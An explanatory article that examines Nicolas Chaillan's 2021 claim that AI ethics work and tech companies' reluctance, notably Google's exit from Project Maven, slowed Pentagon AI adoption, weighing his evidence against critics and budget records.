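# Nicolas Chaillan's claim that AI ethics debates and reluctant tech companies hold back US defense AI

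## Background: Chaillan's post, Google and Project Maven, and the Pentagon's AI ethics principles

Nicolas Chaillan is a French-born software entrepreneur who served as the first chief software officer of the US Air Force. He announced his resignation in September 2021, and the following month he told the Financial Times that China was already beating the United States in artificial intelligence (AI) and cyber capabilities. The War Zone's *Ex-Air Force Tech Boss Eviscerates Pentagon For Already Losing The AI Race* highlighted two of the causes he gave, Google's unwillingness to work with the Pentagon and moral debate over AI that slowed American progress. He said Chinese companies worked for their government with few such scruples.

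Both complaints rely on background that Chaillan could expect a defense audience to know. In 2018, Google declined to renew its contract on Project Maven, a Pentagon program that uses machine learning to analyze drone footage. In February 2020, the Department of Defense (DoD) adopted five ethical principles for its own AI. China had a policy of military-civil fusion, which was meant to make civilian companies and universities serve its armed forces.

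### Chaillan's career, resignation letter and businesses

Chaillan started his first company at 16 and went on to found 12 in twenty years, according to Business Chief's profile *Nicolas Chaillan*. He entered government in 2016 as chief architect at the Department of Homeland Security. The Pentagon hired him in August 2018 as a "highly qualified expert", a contract category for hiring outsiders quickly, and he became the Air Force's chief software officer in May 2019, according to the dates in FedScoop's *Air Force software chief Nic Chaillan resigns*. Accounts that say he was chief software officer from 2018 treat the two jobs as one.

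Chaillan's job was mostly about how the Air Force builds and buys software. He promoted DevSecOps, in which programmers release small updates continually and check security at every step, rather than delivering one large product late and testing it at the end, as the older method does. His team helped set up Platform One, a shared development environment with its own security accreditation. Software built there is automatically authorized for use, a step that otherwise takes months. His job also covered AI. The job description quoted in The Stack (2021) lists "AI and ML technologies" among the things he was to spread through the acquisition workforce. But the head of AI ethics policy worked in a different office, the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC), which was the Pentagon's central AI office from 2018 to 2022.

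Chaillan posted his resignation letter on LinkedIn on September 2, 2021, under the title "It is time to say goodbye". In the long letter, he angrily criticized the Pentagon's IT management. He asked the Pentagon to stop putting majors and lieutenant colonels with no IT background in charge of cloud and security systems for one to four million users. "We would not put a pilot in the cockpit without extensive flight training," he wrote. He said that he and the Air Force's chief information officer, Lauren Knausenberger, were "running in circles" over connectivity, cloud services and other basics that any outside organization would find trivial. He called leaders' refusal to make DevSecOps mandatory, even for new custom software, "borderline criminal". He also wrote that his office had no billet (an authorized staff position) and no funding that year or the next.

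Chaillan presented a broken promise about money as one of his main reasons for leaving. The Joint Staff had asked him to produce, within four months, a first working version of Joint All-Domain Command and Control (JADC2), a plan to connect the sensors of all the military services in one network. He had scoped and begun the work when the Joint Staff told him that the 2022 budget had no money for it. FCW's *Air Force chief software officer to resign* (2021) quotes him as writing that the department "could not even find $20 [million]".

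The passages of the letter quoted in the defense and technology press don't mention Google or AI ethics. Chaillan presented AI as an achievement, taking credit for bringing it "to the jets to co-pilot the jets alongside our Air Force pilots", as Nextgov's *Air Force’s First Software Chief Steps Down* (2021) reported. In the extracts that Air & Space Forces Magazine printed, he worried about China's larger population, which the United States could match only by being "smarter, more efficient, and forward-leaning". Air Force Times (2021) quoted him as saying that adversaries had moved ahead "while we wasted time in bureaucracy". Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, interpreted the resignation similarly. At a Senate Armed Services Committee hearing in the weeks after it, he cited it as a sign of frustration over the lack of investment in joint command and control, The Washington Times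 (2021) reported.

In his resignation letter, Chaillan listed money, staffing and rank as the things that had stopped him from doing his job. His complaints about Google and ethics reached the public only in the October interviews. This doesn't prove that he made them up afterwards, since a resignation letter is about one's own office and he had no contract with Google to lose.

He also had, and still has, a commercial stake in how the Pentagon buys technology. In October 2021, Verdict reported that his LinkedIn profile listed him as founder and chief technology officer of Prevent Breach, a cybersecurity startup selling to federal agencies and private companies. He later founded Ask Sage, which sells government users a secure generative AI platform with a choice of models from different vendors. BigBear.ai, a publicly traded defense contractor, agreed to buy Ask Sage in November 2025 and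 completed the $250 million cash purchase at the end of that year. According to the company's announcement, *BigBear.ai Finalizes $250M Acquisition of Ask Sage*, the platform had more than 100,000 users in 16,000 government teams. Virginia Business reported that Chaillan would become BigBear.ai's chief technology officer under the deal.

Chaillan's business interests can conflict with the Pentagon's use of AI from large tech companies. Twenty-nine days after BigBear.ai announced its purchase of Ask Sage, the Pentagon launched GenAI.mil, a free service for its staff that does much of what Ask Sage does. When the Pentagon then said it would add ChatGPT and Grok, Chaillan called the move "stupid, wasteful and moronic", according to Hunterbrook's *Did The Pentagon-OpenAI Deal Kill BigBear?* (Hunterbrook's affiliated fund had bet against BigBear.ai's shares). Google, which Chaillan faulted in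 2021 for staying away from the Pentagon, now helps supply GenAI.mil, which competes with his employer's product.

### Project Maven and Google's AI principles

Robert Work, then deputy secretary of defense, created Project Maven on April 26, 2017. His memo, the Department of Defense's *Establishment of an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team (Project Maven)* (2017), gave the team the narrow first task of automating part of the work of watching drone video in the campaign against the Islamic State. The military had far more video than its analysts could watch. Twenty-one analysts worked full-time on video from one airborne sensor system, Gorgon Stare, and got through about 15 percent of what it recorded.

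Project Maven used ordinary computer vision. People labeled objects in stored footage, and engineers trained algorithms on the labeled images. The finished software was meant to detect and classify objects in new footage and alert an analyst, with the first version covering 38 classes of object. Colonel Drew Cukor, the Marine who led the team, hoped that one analyst would eventually do the work of two or three. In the Department of Defense's *Project Maven to Deploy Computer Algorithms to War Zone by Year’s End*, from the summer of 2017, Cukor said that AI would not be selecting targets "any time soon". He also said the Pentagon could build such a system only "with commercial partners alongside us", so one company's change of mind could matter a great deal.

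Google became one of those partners in September 2017, on an 18-month contract. The technology site Gizmodo revealed the work in March 2018, and a protest began inside the company. By April 4, more than 3,100 employees, including dozens of senior engineers, had signed a letter to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai. "We believe that Google should not be in the business of war," they wrote, as Shane and Wakabayashi (2018) reported in *Google Workers Urge C.E.O. to Pull Out of Pentagon A.I. Project*. They asked Pichai to cancel the contract and announce that Google would never build "warfare technology". They worried that software that picks out objects for an analyst could also help aim a drone strike. By mid-May, about a dozen employees were resigning over the contract, according to Gizmodo reporting cited by Fortune (2018).

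On June 1, 2018, Diane Greene, the head of Google's cloud business, told staff that "there will be no follow-on to Maven" once the contract ran out in March 2019. The letter had passed 4,000 signatures by then, according to Bloomberg's *Google Won't Renew Pentagon AI Drone Deal After Staff Backlash* (2018). That was about one in twenty Google employees. Google did not break the contract, although people often describe it as having quit Maven. Greene (2018), in *Incorporating Google’s AI Principles into Google Cloud*, rejected calls to cancel it, writing that "Google Cloud honors its contracts". Her division was still seeking military customers, and at the time of the announcement it was bidding for the Pentagon's multibillion-dollar cloud contract, known as JEDI.

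Google published its AI principles on June 7, six days after Greene's announcement. They consist of seven general aims, such as avoiding unfair bias and being accountable to people, and a list of four things for which Google said it would not design or deploy AI:

- anything that does harm on balance, or probably would (if the risk was material, Google would go ahead only where it believed the benefits far outweighed it)
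- weapons, or other technologies whose "principal purpose or implementation" is to injure people or directly facilitate injury
- tools that collect or use information for surveillance in breach of international norms
- technologies meant for ends that go against established principles of human rights and international law

In the document's next paragraph, which is quoted less often, Google said it would keep working with governments and the military "in many other areas", and named cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue. The published policy therefore allowed work on defending government networks, the field in which Chaillan would say Google's reluctance hurt most. It is also unclear whether the weapons clause covered Maven. The principal purpose of software that finds vehicles in a video is not to injure people, though one can argue that it facilitates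 injury. Google had dropped the follow-on work before it published any rule about weapons.

Google removed the pledge from its public website in February 2025 and in 2026 agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks (Nolan, 2026, *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*).

### The Pentagon's five principles

The Pentagon began its own work on AI ethics in 2018, the year of the Google protest, when Defense Secretary Jim Mattis asked the Defense Innovation Board to draft ethical principles for military AI. The board, a semi-independent panel that advises the department's leaders, met with lawyers, computer scientists and human rights organizations and delivered a proposal on October 31, 2019. Mark Esper, who had since become secretary, accepted it on February 24, 2020, after an internal review. Klare (2020), in *Pentagon Invests in AI,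 Issues Principles*, traced the concern about military AI to three fears: that autonomous weapons might act outside the laws of war, that biased algorithms would produce unfair or illegal results, and that nobody would be able to find the flaw responsible.

Each principle has a one-word name and a sentence of explanation. In the wording that Vergun (2021), in *DoD Incorporating AI Ethics Into Systems Engineering*, gave for DoD News, they come to this:

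- Responsible: personnel use appropriate judgment and care, and remain responsible for how the department develops, deploys and uses AI.
- Equitable: the department takes deliberate steps to minimize unintended bias.
- Traceable: the people involved understand how a system works, and its methods, data sources and design are open to audit.
- Reliable: every system has a well-defined use, and the department tests its safety, security and effectiveness for that use throughout its life.
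- Governable: engineers design systems to detect and avoid unintended consequences, and so that people can disengage or switch off one that misbehaves.

None of the principles forbids a kind of weapon or sets a waiting period. A careful engineer would want most of them anyway, and a program manager could meet a good part of the requirements with testing and paperwork. In early 2020 the principles had hardly been put into practice, so there was little evidence of how much time this would take. Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who then ran the JAIC, said that writing the principles "was the easy part" and that the hard part was working out where to apply them. Esper said in the same announcement that the United States "must accelerate the adoption of AI", and he did not present the principles as a reason to slow down. The department's budget request for 2021 included $800 million for the JAIC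 and Project Maven together.

The principles were also relevant to companies like Google. Alka Patel, who headed AI ethics policy at the JAIC, said in January 2021 that firms and their employees needed assurance that the military would use what they built ethically. If she was right, some of the ethics work that Chaillan blamed for delays was meant to reduce companies' reluctance to work with the military, which he also blamed.

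### Military-civil fusion and Robert Work's criticism

Military-civil fusion, also translated as civil-military integration, is China's policy of making civilian companies, universities and technology serve its military, the People's Liberation Army (PLA). In 2018, Breaking Defense's *Google Helps Chinese Military, Why Not US?* described the policy in sweeping terms, saying that the PLA has relationships with every major company and university and that passing information to it is a patriotic duty. This describes what Beijing asks for but leaves open how much the PLA gets.

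The article covered a speech by Work, who had left the Pentagon by then. Speaking at a conference in June 2018, within weeks of Google's decision, he drew the contrast that Chaillan would draw three years later. Google would not help the American military look for objects in video, which Work called "the absolutely least objectionable thing" the Pentagon could have asked of it. Yet it was opening an AI center in Beijing with several hundred engineers, and Work said that because of China's fusion policy, the Chinese military would use "anything that's going on in that center". He inferred this from the policy and did not cite any specific research that had gone from the center to the PLA.

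Work also argued that although Maven's analysis might end in "us taking a shot", it might equally save 500 Americans, allies or innocent civilians from an attack. He said Google's employees had created "an enormous moral hazard" for themselves by refusing. Nature's commentary *AI researchers should help with some military work* (2018), published that month, used the same phrase for a somewhat different worry. It argued that armed forces will adopt AI whatever Google does, and that they will need talented researchers to help them avoid crossing ethical lines.

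Work, defending a program he had founded, said he hoped Google was not the "canary in the coal mine" for other technology companies. Breaking Defense doubted that ethics kept most of them away. It reported that the main barrier was bureaucracy: complex regulations, restrictions from Congress, and a market that looked small and low-margin beside the consumer one. Eric Gillespie, the founder of Govini, a data company with Work on its board, said that only two of the world's top 100 AI companies did business with the Pentagon. He said the words "government customers" in a business plan were "the kiss of death" for a startup seeking money from the best Silicon Valley investors.

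## What Chaillan argued in the 2021 interviews

Chaillan made his case in three interviews in the fall of 2021, with the Financial Times, The Washington Times and The Epoch Times. The Financial Times interview came first, on October 10, and made news because of its forecast. "We have no competing fighting chance against China in 15 to 20 years," Chaillan said, and he called the outcome "already a done deal". Faulconbridge, who reported the interview for Reuters, only paraphrased his complaints about Google, ethical debates and slow innovation. Faulconbridge also paraphrased his contrast with Chinese companies, which he said had to work with their government and invested in AI without regard to ethics. Only the words "massive investment" are quoted, so it is hard to tell how strongly Chaillan put the contrast.

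The Washington Times published its interview a day later and quoted Chaillan directly on both subjects. He said the United States could not go on commissioning reports and "spend 50 to 60% of the AI funding we get on ethics". He cited no budget line or document for that figure. In the full sentence he is complaining about what Congress asks of the Pentagon, so he could have meant either the share the department spent or the share he thought Congress wanted it to spend. "We" could also mean either the Air Force or the whole department.

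Chaillan said that "a lot of these techies effectively despise the U.S. military" but had no objection when their own companies did business with China. He attributed this partly to ignorance, since "they don't see the classified stuff we see", and partly to Chinese influence that Silicon Valley did not notice. He found it "scary" that all of America's advances in AI might come from private companies that would work with China but not with their own government.

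### Hostile staff or a secretive Pentagon

In the Epoch Times interview, Chaillan put much more of the blame on the Pentagon. Jan Jekielek, host of the newspaper's program American Thought Leaders, asked whether technology executives would cooperate if they knew the true nature of the threat. "Most of these companies aren't cleared," Chaillan replied in the edited transcript, *US Has Fallen Behind in the Artificial Intelligence Race*. He said the most innovative AI companies, and the smaller ones, had no security clearances. The program's notes, *Nicolas Chaillan, Former Pentagon Software Chief*, quote him as saying that companies would soon see the danger "if we stopped over-classifying information".

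In the same interview, Chaillan still blamed the tech industry's reluctance. He said that people in the industry failed to understand that better weapons "can prevent mistakes and save lives", and that they could not just live in a "Silicon Valley bubble". But he also said that American companies had "no choice" but to work with the Chinese Communist Party because the Pentagon had not managed to partner with them. A company in that position is short of customers and may have no objection to military work.

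These explanations call for different remedies. If engineers despise the military, a clearance will not help much, and the Pentagon has to persuade them, compel them or find other suppliers. If companies stay away because they can't see the threat or can't get access to defense work, the Pentagon can fix a good deal of the problem itself. Each explanation can fit different companies. Google's protesters knew what Maven was for and objected to it, while a startup without a clearance may never learn enough about a project to object.

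The remedies that Chaillan proposed in 2021 mostly fit the second explanation:

- make agile development and DevSecOps mandatory for new programs, and train the acquisition workforce in them
- invest in "enterprise services", meaning shared IT that the whole department can use
- classify less, so that companies can see what the military sees
- communicate better with industry and bring all American companies "in the fight"
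- bring the supply chains for advanced chips and software back to the United States

Chaillan did not propose a law to make companies cooperate or say which ethics work to cut. The War Zone wrote at the time that he apparently had no solution to the moral questions he said were slowing the country down.

### The argument step by step

Chaillan never set out the whole argument in one place. Its most persuasive form draws on all three interviews and on a later one with CBN News:

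1. Private companies build the best AI.
2. American companies can refuse to share it with their military, and Chinese companies can't.
3. The Pentagon spends much of its AI money and time on ethics, which leaves less for working systems.
4. AI improves with data and use, so a country that loses a few years may never make them up.

According to the program notes for the Epoch Times interview, Chaillan thought American companies were still ahead in technology. If he is right, the United States could have the world's best AI companies and still field worse military AI than China.

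Few people would dispute that private companies lead AI research. Jim Waldo, a Harvard computer scientist less pessimistic than Chaillan about the race, told The Washington Times that the idea of the military leading it was "sort of laughable".

Chaillan had one well-documented example of an American company refusing to work with the military, Google's decision not to renew its Maven contract. His evidence that Chinese companies comply was their legal and political obligation to do so, and he gave no case of one handing over a technology that the PLA then used. He may have known of some, since he referred several times to classified information, but readers can't check that. To his credit, he offered to testify to Congress and asked that part of the hearing be unclassified so that the public could listen.

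Chaillan gave the least support for his claim about ethics. He cited a percentage without a source and did not name a project that an ethics review had delayed. He also conflated spending with delay. An expensive research program on ethics may delay nothing, so even a correct spending figure would not show whether ethics slowed the Pentagon down.

Chaillan offered more evidence about speed. He told The Washington Times that SpaceX could update its software in a day, while the government would take one to five years. But this comparison is about how the government builds and approves software in general, which was his field, and doesn't involve ethics.

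In CBN News' *Experts Warn That US Must Act Now in Tech Rivalry With China*, Chaillan argued that lost time compounds because China's 1.4 billion people produce a "massive volume of data" and AI learns better from more data, so at some point "you can't physically catch up". This argument is plausible for some uses, such as surveillance, but weaker for others, because data on what people buy or where they walk does little to train software that has to find a submarine. He also gave different deadlines in different interviews. He told the Financial Times that the United States would have no chance in 15 to 20 years, Jekielek that in 10 years it would be too late to fix the problem, and CBN News that without tremendous progress within six months the country would be trying to catch up rather than keep up. These deadlines can be reconciled, since the date of a defeat is later than the last date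 for preventing it, but they do not seem to come from a single forecast.

### "I never said we lost"

Within days of the Financial Times interview, Chaillan wrote on LinkedIn, "I never said we lost." He said he had argued that the United States would have no chance of winning in 15 years if it did not wake up now, and that China already led in AI and cyber. The post, as quoted in Verdict, summarized the choice as "Either we are smarter and more agile or we lose." Overt Defense's *Former Air Force Chief Software Officer* (2021) set the post beside the interview quotation it was meant to correct, "it is already over in my opinion". The two statements are hard to reconcile. The most charitable reading is that he was exaggerating in the interview and meant the conditional version all along, which is also what he told Jekielek.

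More than three years later, Chaillan clarified his position again. In *The DeepSeek Psyop Explained*, he told Jekielek (2025) that he had always said the United States was doing very well "but the DOD was losing", and he suggested that his French accent had obscured the point. The 2021 program notes partly support this account, but his unqualified statements that China was leading do not.

Even after the correction, Raj Iyer, the Army's chief information officer, publicly disputed Chaillan's claim. When reporters asked him about it at an Army conference that October, he called it "absolutely not true". According to Breaking Defense's *‘Absolutely Not True’* (2021), Iyer said the Pentagon had "tight integration" with industry and with allies, who shared intelligence with it, whereas the Chinese were "operating in a vacuum" and relied on cyberattacks to learn what the Americans had. He granted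 that China was good at using AI to control people, but said "we have the best AI technology" if one counted the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies, the rest of the federal government and their industrial partners.

Chaillan's reply on LinkedIn was mostly personal. He called Iyer "incompetent" and said he must resign. He also made two factual accusations, which The War Zone printed. He said Iyer had stopped the Army from sharing the Air Force's cloud services and was paying to build separate ones, and that Iyer was wrong to say Army systems had AI built in from the start. "This is a joke and anyone in DoD knows this," Chaillan wrote.

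Iyer and Chaillan were partly talking about different things. Iyer counted the technology that American companies owned, while Chaillan was concerned with how much of it had reached the armed forces. They contradicted each other about relations with industry, which Iyer called tight and Chaillan thought were failing, but neither gave an example of a company that had or hadn't cooperated. Neither brought up ethics in this exchange.

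The Air Force was friendlier, and its secretary, Frank Kendall, invited Chaillan to discuss his recommendations. Chaillan told The Washington Times that he had agreed to serve as an unpaid consultant, but the Air Force's spokesman said only that the two men had "left open the potential to engage in future discussions".

### Support from Michael Orme and Rachel Bovard

Michael Orme, a China specialist at the research company GlobalData, told Verdict, "The guy's right." Orme said that China's leaders had worked hard on AI since March 2016, when a Google program, AlphaGo, beat a world champion at the board game Go. He said they had the advantages of an authoritarian system, a population that generally accepted the loss of privacy, and companies bound by civil-military fusion. He cited Wu Dao 2.0, a large AI model from the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, as an example of Chinese progress.

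This supports Chaillan's view of China more than his view of the Pentagon. Orme did not claim to know what the Pentagon spent on ethics, and a research model from an academy is poor evidence of what companies hand to the PLA. Verdict also noted that China had just issued its own ethical guidelines for AI. Those guidelines are little evidence of how companies behave, but they do mean that "without regard to ethics" is too simple a description.

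Rachel Bovard applied Chaillan's point about Google to antitrust policy, which he had not done. Congress was then considering antitrust bills aimed at large technology companies, and Google's defenders argued that weakening the company would help China. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive and the chairman of the NSCAI, had said that breaking it up would "set us back against China". Bovard replied in a Federalist article, *In The Race for AI Dominance, Google Is An Unreliable Ally*, that a company that turned down Pentagon AI work and opened an AI office in Beijing could not claim to be a national champion. She wanted competition policy to make room for new companies that would serve the country better.

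This works fairly well as an answer to Schmidt, because Google can't easily decline military work while asking for protection on military grounds. But Bovard offered no evidence that smaller rivals would be keener to do that work, and one reason to doubt it is that Eric Gillespie described investors in 2018 who avoided startups with government customers. Bovard was also less dismissive of ethics than Chaillan, calling it "a critical component" of AI development. The article's complaint was that staff protests and internal disputes at Google, such as the one over the departure of the AI ethics researcher Timnit Gebru, kept interrupting the company's research.

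### What he has said since

Chaillan was later milder about ethics in principle, though not about what the Pentagon spent on it. In a 2023 Forcepoint podcast, *AI Doesn't Respect National Borders with Nicolas Chaillan*, he said that the task was to balance ethics, innovation, compliance and security, and "I'm not saying we should ignore ethics". He mainly attacked proposals to regulate AI or pause its development. He argued that large companies asked for regulation because they could afford the paperwork and new competitors could not, and that China would promise to join a pause and then carry on developing AI.

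Chaillan went into most detail in his February 2025 interview with Jekielek. He said he was "very concerned" about the money spent on AI ethics during the four years of the Biden administration. He was outside the government for most of that time. Jekielek objected that the military clearly needed some ethical framework. Chaillan agreed, but said this did not mean spending "100% of your budget on ethics". He would spend 5 percent on ethics and 95 percent on capabilities.

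This is Chaillan's most useful statement on the subject because it makes his complaint about the share of spending that goes to ethics. If the Pentagon was already spending less than 5 percent of its AI budget on ethics, it was not spending too much by his own standard. He also complained that money was going on "debating whether or not to use AI", but the Pentagon's five AI principles of 2020 assume that it will use AI and set out how.

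Chaillan was less absolute about weapons than his 2021 interviews might suggest. He told Jekielek that the military should be "very cautious" about putting AI on weapons, but would have to because China would. He said a human should authorize the fight and then "get out of the way" when two AI-powered weapons faced each other.

Chaillan still said that "Silicon Valley refused to work with DOD many times", but he now complained at least as much about how the Pentagon treated willing companies, saying that it illegally used research money to compete with them. His example was NIPRGPT, a chatbot that the Air Force had built for its own staff. It competed with Ask Sage, which Chaillan was by then selling to the same customers. Two months later, on The Pair Program's *How We Hatched* (2025), he blamed clearances and the "DoD bubble" of established contractors for keeping out startups and innovative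 companies.

Chaillan had asked in 2021 for the kind of cooperation that brought Google and OpenAI models to GenAI.mil, but he disliked the product. In LinkedIn posts from early 2026 quoted by Hunterbrook, he complained that users had to start over whenever they switched models, and wrote that the Pentagon was at least moving, but "in the wrong direction".

Chaillan left BigBear.ai that February, according to *These startups are racing to make AI safe* (German, 2026). The article opens with a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, which is the closest parallel to Google and Maven since 2018. Anthropic had demanded assurances that the Pentagon would not use its models for domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon responded by barring federal agencies and contractors from doing business with the company. In the article, Chaillan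 puts the market for secure AI at $2 billion and discusses compliance paperwork, but he gives no opinion on Anthropic's demands.

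## Whether AI ethics work slowed the Pentagon

When reporters asked about Chaillan's Financial Times interview, Pentagon spokesman John Kirby said, "He's entitled to his views, of course." Kirby said the department was advancing AI "in a responsible way" with industry and academia and still had a lot of work to do, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon not conceding AI and cyber dominance to China*. His reply did not address whether ethics work causes delays.

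Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin had been franker three months earlier, when he told a conference of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) that "evaluations of the legal and ethical implications of novel tech can take time". Congress had created the commission to advise on AI and defense. Breaking Defense's *SecDef Austin Commits US To ‘Responsible AI’* reported that he said the United States would "compete to win" against China but "do it the right way". Austin and Chaillan agreed that ethics work took time but disagreed about whether it was worthwhile, and neither said how much time it took.

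### Other replies to Chaillan

The angriest reply came from the technology writer Tristan Greene, in The Next Web's *Sorry former Pentagon expert, but China is nowhere near winning the AI race* (2021). Greene pointed out that Google was worth over a trillion dollars and Baidu, one of China's top AI companies, about $55 billion, that American universities were stronger, and that the Pentagon had its own research agency, DARPA. But a company's market value doesn't help the armed forces if the company won't work with them, and Greene granted that no law required Amazon to do so. Greene also wrote that "in China, all research is military research", a stronger claim than Chaillan had made. On ethics, Greene called Chaillan's case baseless without examining whether ethics work had slowed the Pentagon.

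Duncan Jones, head of cybersecurity at the quantum computing company Cambridge Quantum, told Verdict that "there is no right or wrong amount of ethical considerations" and that each society chooses its own balance. Here he defends a country's right to accept some delay, but he doesn't deny that there is one.

Adam Clark Estes replied in a Vox essay, *Maybe losing the AI race to China isn't such a bad idea*, which the blog anonvox (2021) reposted in full. The essay is milder than its title. Estes asked whether the United States wanted to win "at all costs" and argued that it could regulate algorithms while competing with China. Most of the examples were civilian, such as self-driving cars, social media and the Chinese app WeChat, so the essay has little bearing on how fast the Pentagon can field software.

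The most useful reply to Chaillan is *Eye to eye in AI* (Nurkin and Konaev, 2022), a report for the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank. It cited his Financial Times interview as an example of a "fatalist perspective" that Nurkin and Konaev did not share. They agreed that time was short, but they blamed a siloed bureaucracy, an antiquated procurement system, and a risk-averse culture. They did not list ethics as an obstacle, and they wanted the Pentagon to do more ethics work by turning its principles into common technical standards and tests. The report's sponsor, Accrete AI, would gain from easier procurement, as would other AI companies, but Chaillan had made the same complaints about procurement and bureaucracy himself.

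### How ethics work could speed adoption

Other writers have answered the general argument that ethical caution holds back military AI, usually without mentioning Chaillan. Their best point is that soldiers will not use a system they don't trust. Most of the Pentagon's AI programs pair software with a human operator, so Nurkin and Konaev argued that the programs' success depends largely on that trust. They cited a 2021 test of targeting software that had to interpret data from different angles. It was right only about 25 percent of the time, while its confidence scores suggested 90 percent. Analysts would have good reason to switch the software off if they found this out during an operation, and might help to kill the wrong people if they didn't.

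DARPA had the same concern about a more successful system. In August 2020 an AI pilot beat one of the Air Force's top F-16 pilots in a simulated dogfight, and the program's manager described the trials as "all about increasing trust in AI". Participants in *Horizon Scan of Emerging Issues at the Intersection of National Security*, a study of AI and human performance, also thought that military users would need a certain level of confidence in AI before adopting it for wargaming.

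A defender of Chaillan could fairly answer that this is just testing, which any competent engineer would do without an ethics policy. The dispute therefore depends partly on what counts as ethics work. The Pentagon's principle that AI must be "reliable" requires testing throughout a system's life. If testing counts, ethics work takes a good deal of money and time, but cutting it would put worse systems in the field. If only committees, training courses and policy papers count, cutting them would do less harm but also save much less.

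Like Alka Patel at the JAIC, Joshua Marcuse, executive director of the Defense Innovation Board, thought ethics work would help win over engineers. He pointed out in early 2019 that Americans who know how to build AI are free to refuse military work. Without an "ethics-first approach", he said, "we will lose". *Caught in the Middle With AI*, by the law firm Holland & Knight, quotes him and describes the board's immediate aim as a framework for cooperation with Silicon Valley companies and their scientists.

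If Marcuse was right, cutting ethics work could make companies more reluctant, so addressing one of Chaillan's complaints could worsen the other. The conflict is only partial, because Chaillan later said he would keep some ethics spending, and published limits on how the military uses AI may reassure engineers more than a large ethics staff would. Marcuse also made his prediction about engineers' reactions before the board had finished the principles. Still, anyone who wants to cut ethics work to speed up adoption has to consider that engineers might leave as a result.

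Two academic papers, neither of which cites Chaillan, go further and treat public argument as a military advantage. In *The democratic offset*, Thumfart (2023) accepted that authoritarian states may do better at some kinds of AI because they collect citizens' data without restriction. Thumfart proposed building on what democracies do better, which is letting people with different views challenge a decision. Developers of military AI would have to offer at least one alternative way of representing the same data, and the people affected would have a say in the design.

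Thumfart illustrated the idea with a well-known story about American bombers in the Second World War, while describing it as historically incorrect. In the story, officers wanted to add armor where returning planes had bullet holes. The mathematician Abraham Wald realized that planes hit in other places had not come back, so those places needed the armor. A team in which someone can object is more likely to notice such a mistake. But Thumfart called these ideas "philosophical speculations" and asked other researchers to test them, so they can't show whether the Pentagon gained or lost time.

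Xue and Guo, in *AI Cold War with China*, argued that open debate helps American innovation and that central control holds back innovation in China. They were answering Eric Schmidt, the NSCAI's chairman, and others who feared that ethics was a distraction. They also argued that ethics and development do not compete for resources, because development needs computing power and large amounts of data, while ethics needs oversight and better data. This argument is unconvincing when applied to budgets, since the Pentagon can spend the same money on either. It would be more careful to argue that better data improves both.

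Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* gives the only number in this general debate, estimating that the concrete demands of AI safety advocates would affect the race by perhaps 1 to 2 percent. That estimate covers the effect of rules on AI development nationwide, and the Pentagon's reviews could slow defense AI by more or less than that.

### Testing the 50 to 60 percent figure

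Chaillan's claim about spending is easier to check. The Pentagon's 2021 budget request included about $800 million for the JAIC and Project Maven together. If 50 to 60 percent of that had gone to ethics, the ethics work would have cost $400 million to $480 million. The request left out AI projects elsewhere in the department, so applying his percentage to all of the Pentagon's AI spending would give a larger sum.

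The documented ethics work was tiny in comparison. In September 2019 the JAIC had about 60 employees and a budget request of $268 million, and it was planning to hire an ethicist (MilitarySpot, *DoD Seeks Ethicist to Guide Deployment of Artificial Intelligence*, 2019). Half of that request would have been $134 million. By August 2021 the Pentagon had a head of AI ethics policy, a pilot training course for staff who work on AI, and a new coordinating council of senior officials (Stanley-Lockman, *Responsible and Ethical Military AI*, 2021). It is hard to see how these could cost $400 million a year. Even at $250,000 per specialist, that sum would pay for 1,600 people.

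The largest relevant spending that Nurkin and Konaev mentioned was a set of Air Force awards in June 2021, worth more than $18 million, for "trusted artificial intelligence". The money came from separate funds for small businesses and paid for work on making systems secure and effective as well as safe. Even if all of it counted as ethics spending, it would equal about 2 percent of the $800 million. In 2025, Chaillan proposed a standard of 5 percent, under which the Pentagon could have spent $40 million on ethics.

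These records do not give total spending on responsible AI, the Pentagon's name for putting its principles into practice. Much of the cost would fall inside individual programs, as hours that engineers spend on documentation and lawyers spend on review, and nobody could calculate it from a list of offices and awards. That cost would have to be enormous to bring the total to half of all AI spending.

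Chaillan's wording does not make clear whose spending he meant, and he might have counted all testing and security work as ethics. He might also have been giving his impression of how much of the discussion was about ethics, and there is some evidence for that impression. Shanahan, the JAIC's director, said in 2019 that in more than 35 years in uniform he had "never spent the amount of time I am spending now" thinking about the ethical use of AI, as MilitarySpot reported. Ethics work can take up a general's limited attention without costing much money.

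### What the timing shows

The Pentagon kept buying AI while the Defense Innovation Board wrote its ethics proposal, which suggests that the ethics work did not seriously delay it. The board took 15 months, from July 2018 to October 2019, which is slow for five short principles. Stanley-Lockman writes that the process included public consultations, expert roundtables, a tabletop exercise and a classified session in which participants looked for weaknesses. In May 2020, Klare wrote that purchases of AI-enabled weapons seemed to be moving "at top speed".

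Much of the Pentagon's work to apply its AI ethics principles came too late to explain the delays Chaillan had experienced. Deputy Defense Secretary Kathleen Hicks announced the senior council in May 2021, and its report on supply chains was due in late September, weeks after Chaillan posted his resignation letter. The Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, released its guidelines for AI contractors that November.

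The Air Force also used AI in targeting, one of the technology's most sensitive uses, while the principles were in force. Ethics reviews may have delayed this use, but they did not prevent it. In September 2021, the month Chaillan announced his resignation, Air Force Secretary Frank Kendall said the service had deployed AI algorithms for the first time in a "live operational kill chain", the sequence of steps from finding a target to attacking it. The algorithms helped intelligence staff recognize targets, and people still made the decisions.

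The obstacles that Nurkin and Konaev described are better documented, and they affect even software that raises no ethical questions. A startup can get Pentagon money for a prototype fairly easily, but then it has to wait for a place in the department's budget, sometimes for longer than its investors will fund it. People in the business call this gap the "valley of death". Compliance rules add to the problem because small companies, unlike large defense contractors, have no staff who know them. The Pentagon's data is also scattered among offices that don't share it well, which makes it hard to build AI on a large scale.

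One item on their list is closer to Chaillan's complaint. In a department that avoids risk, an official who is nervous about a new system can cite ethics to delay it. Ethics rules could then cause delays that would not appear in any budget or timetable. A few cases of this kind would make Chaillan's argument much stronger.

### China's AI ethics guidelines

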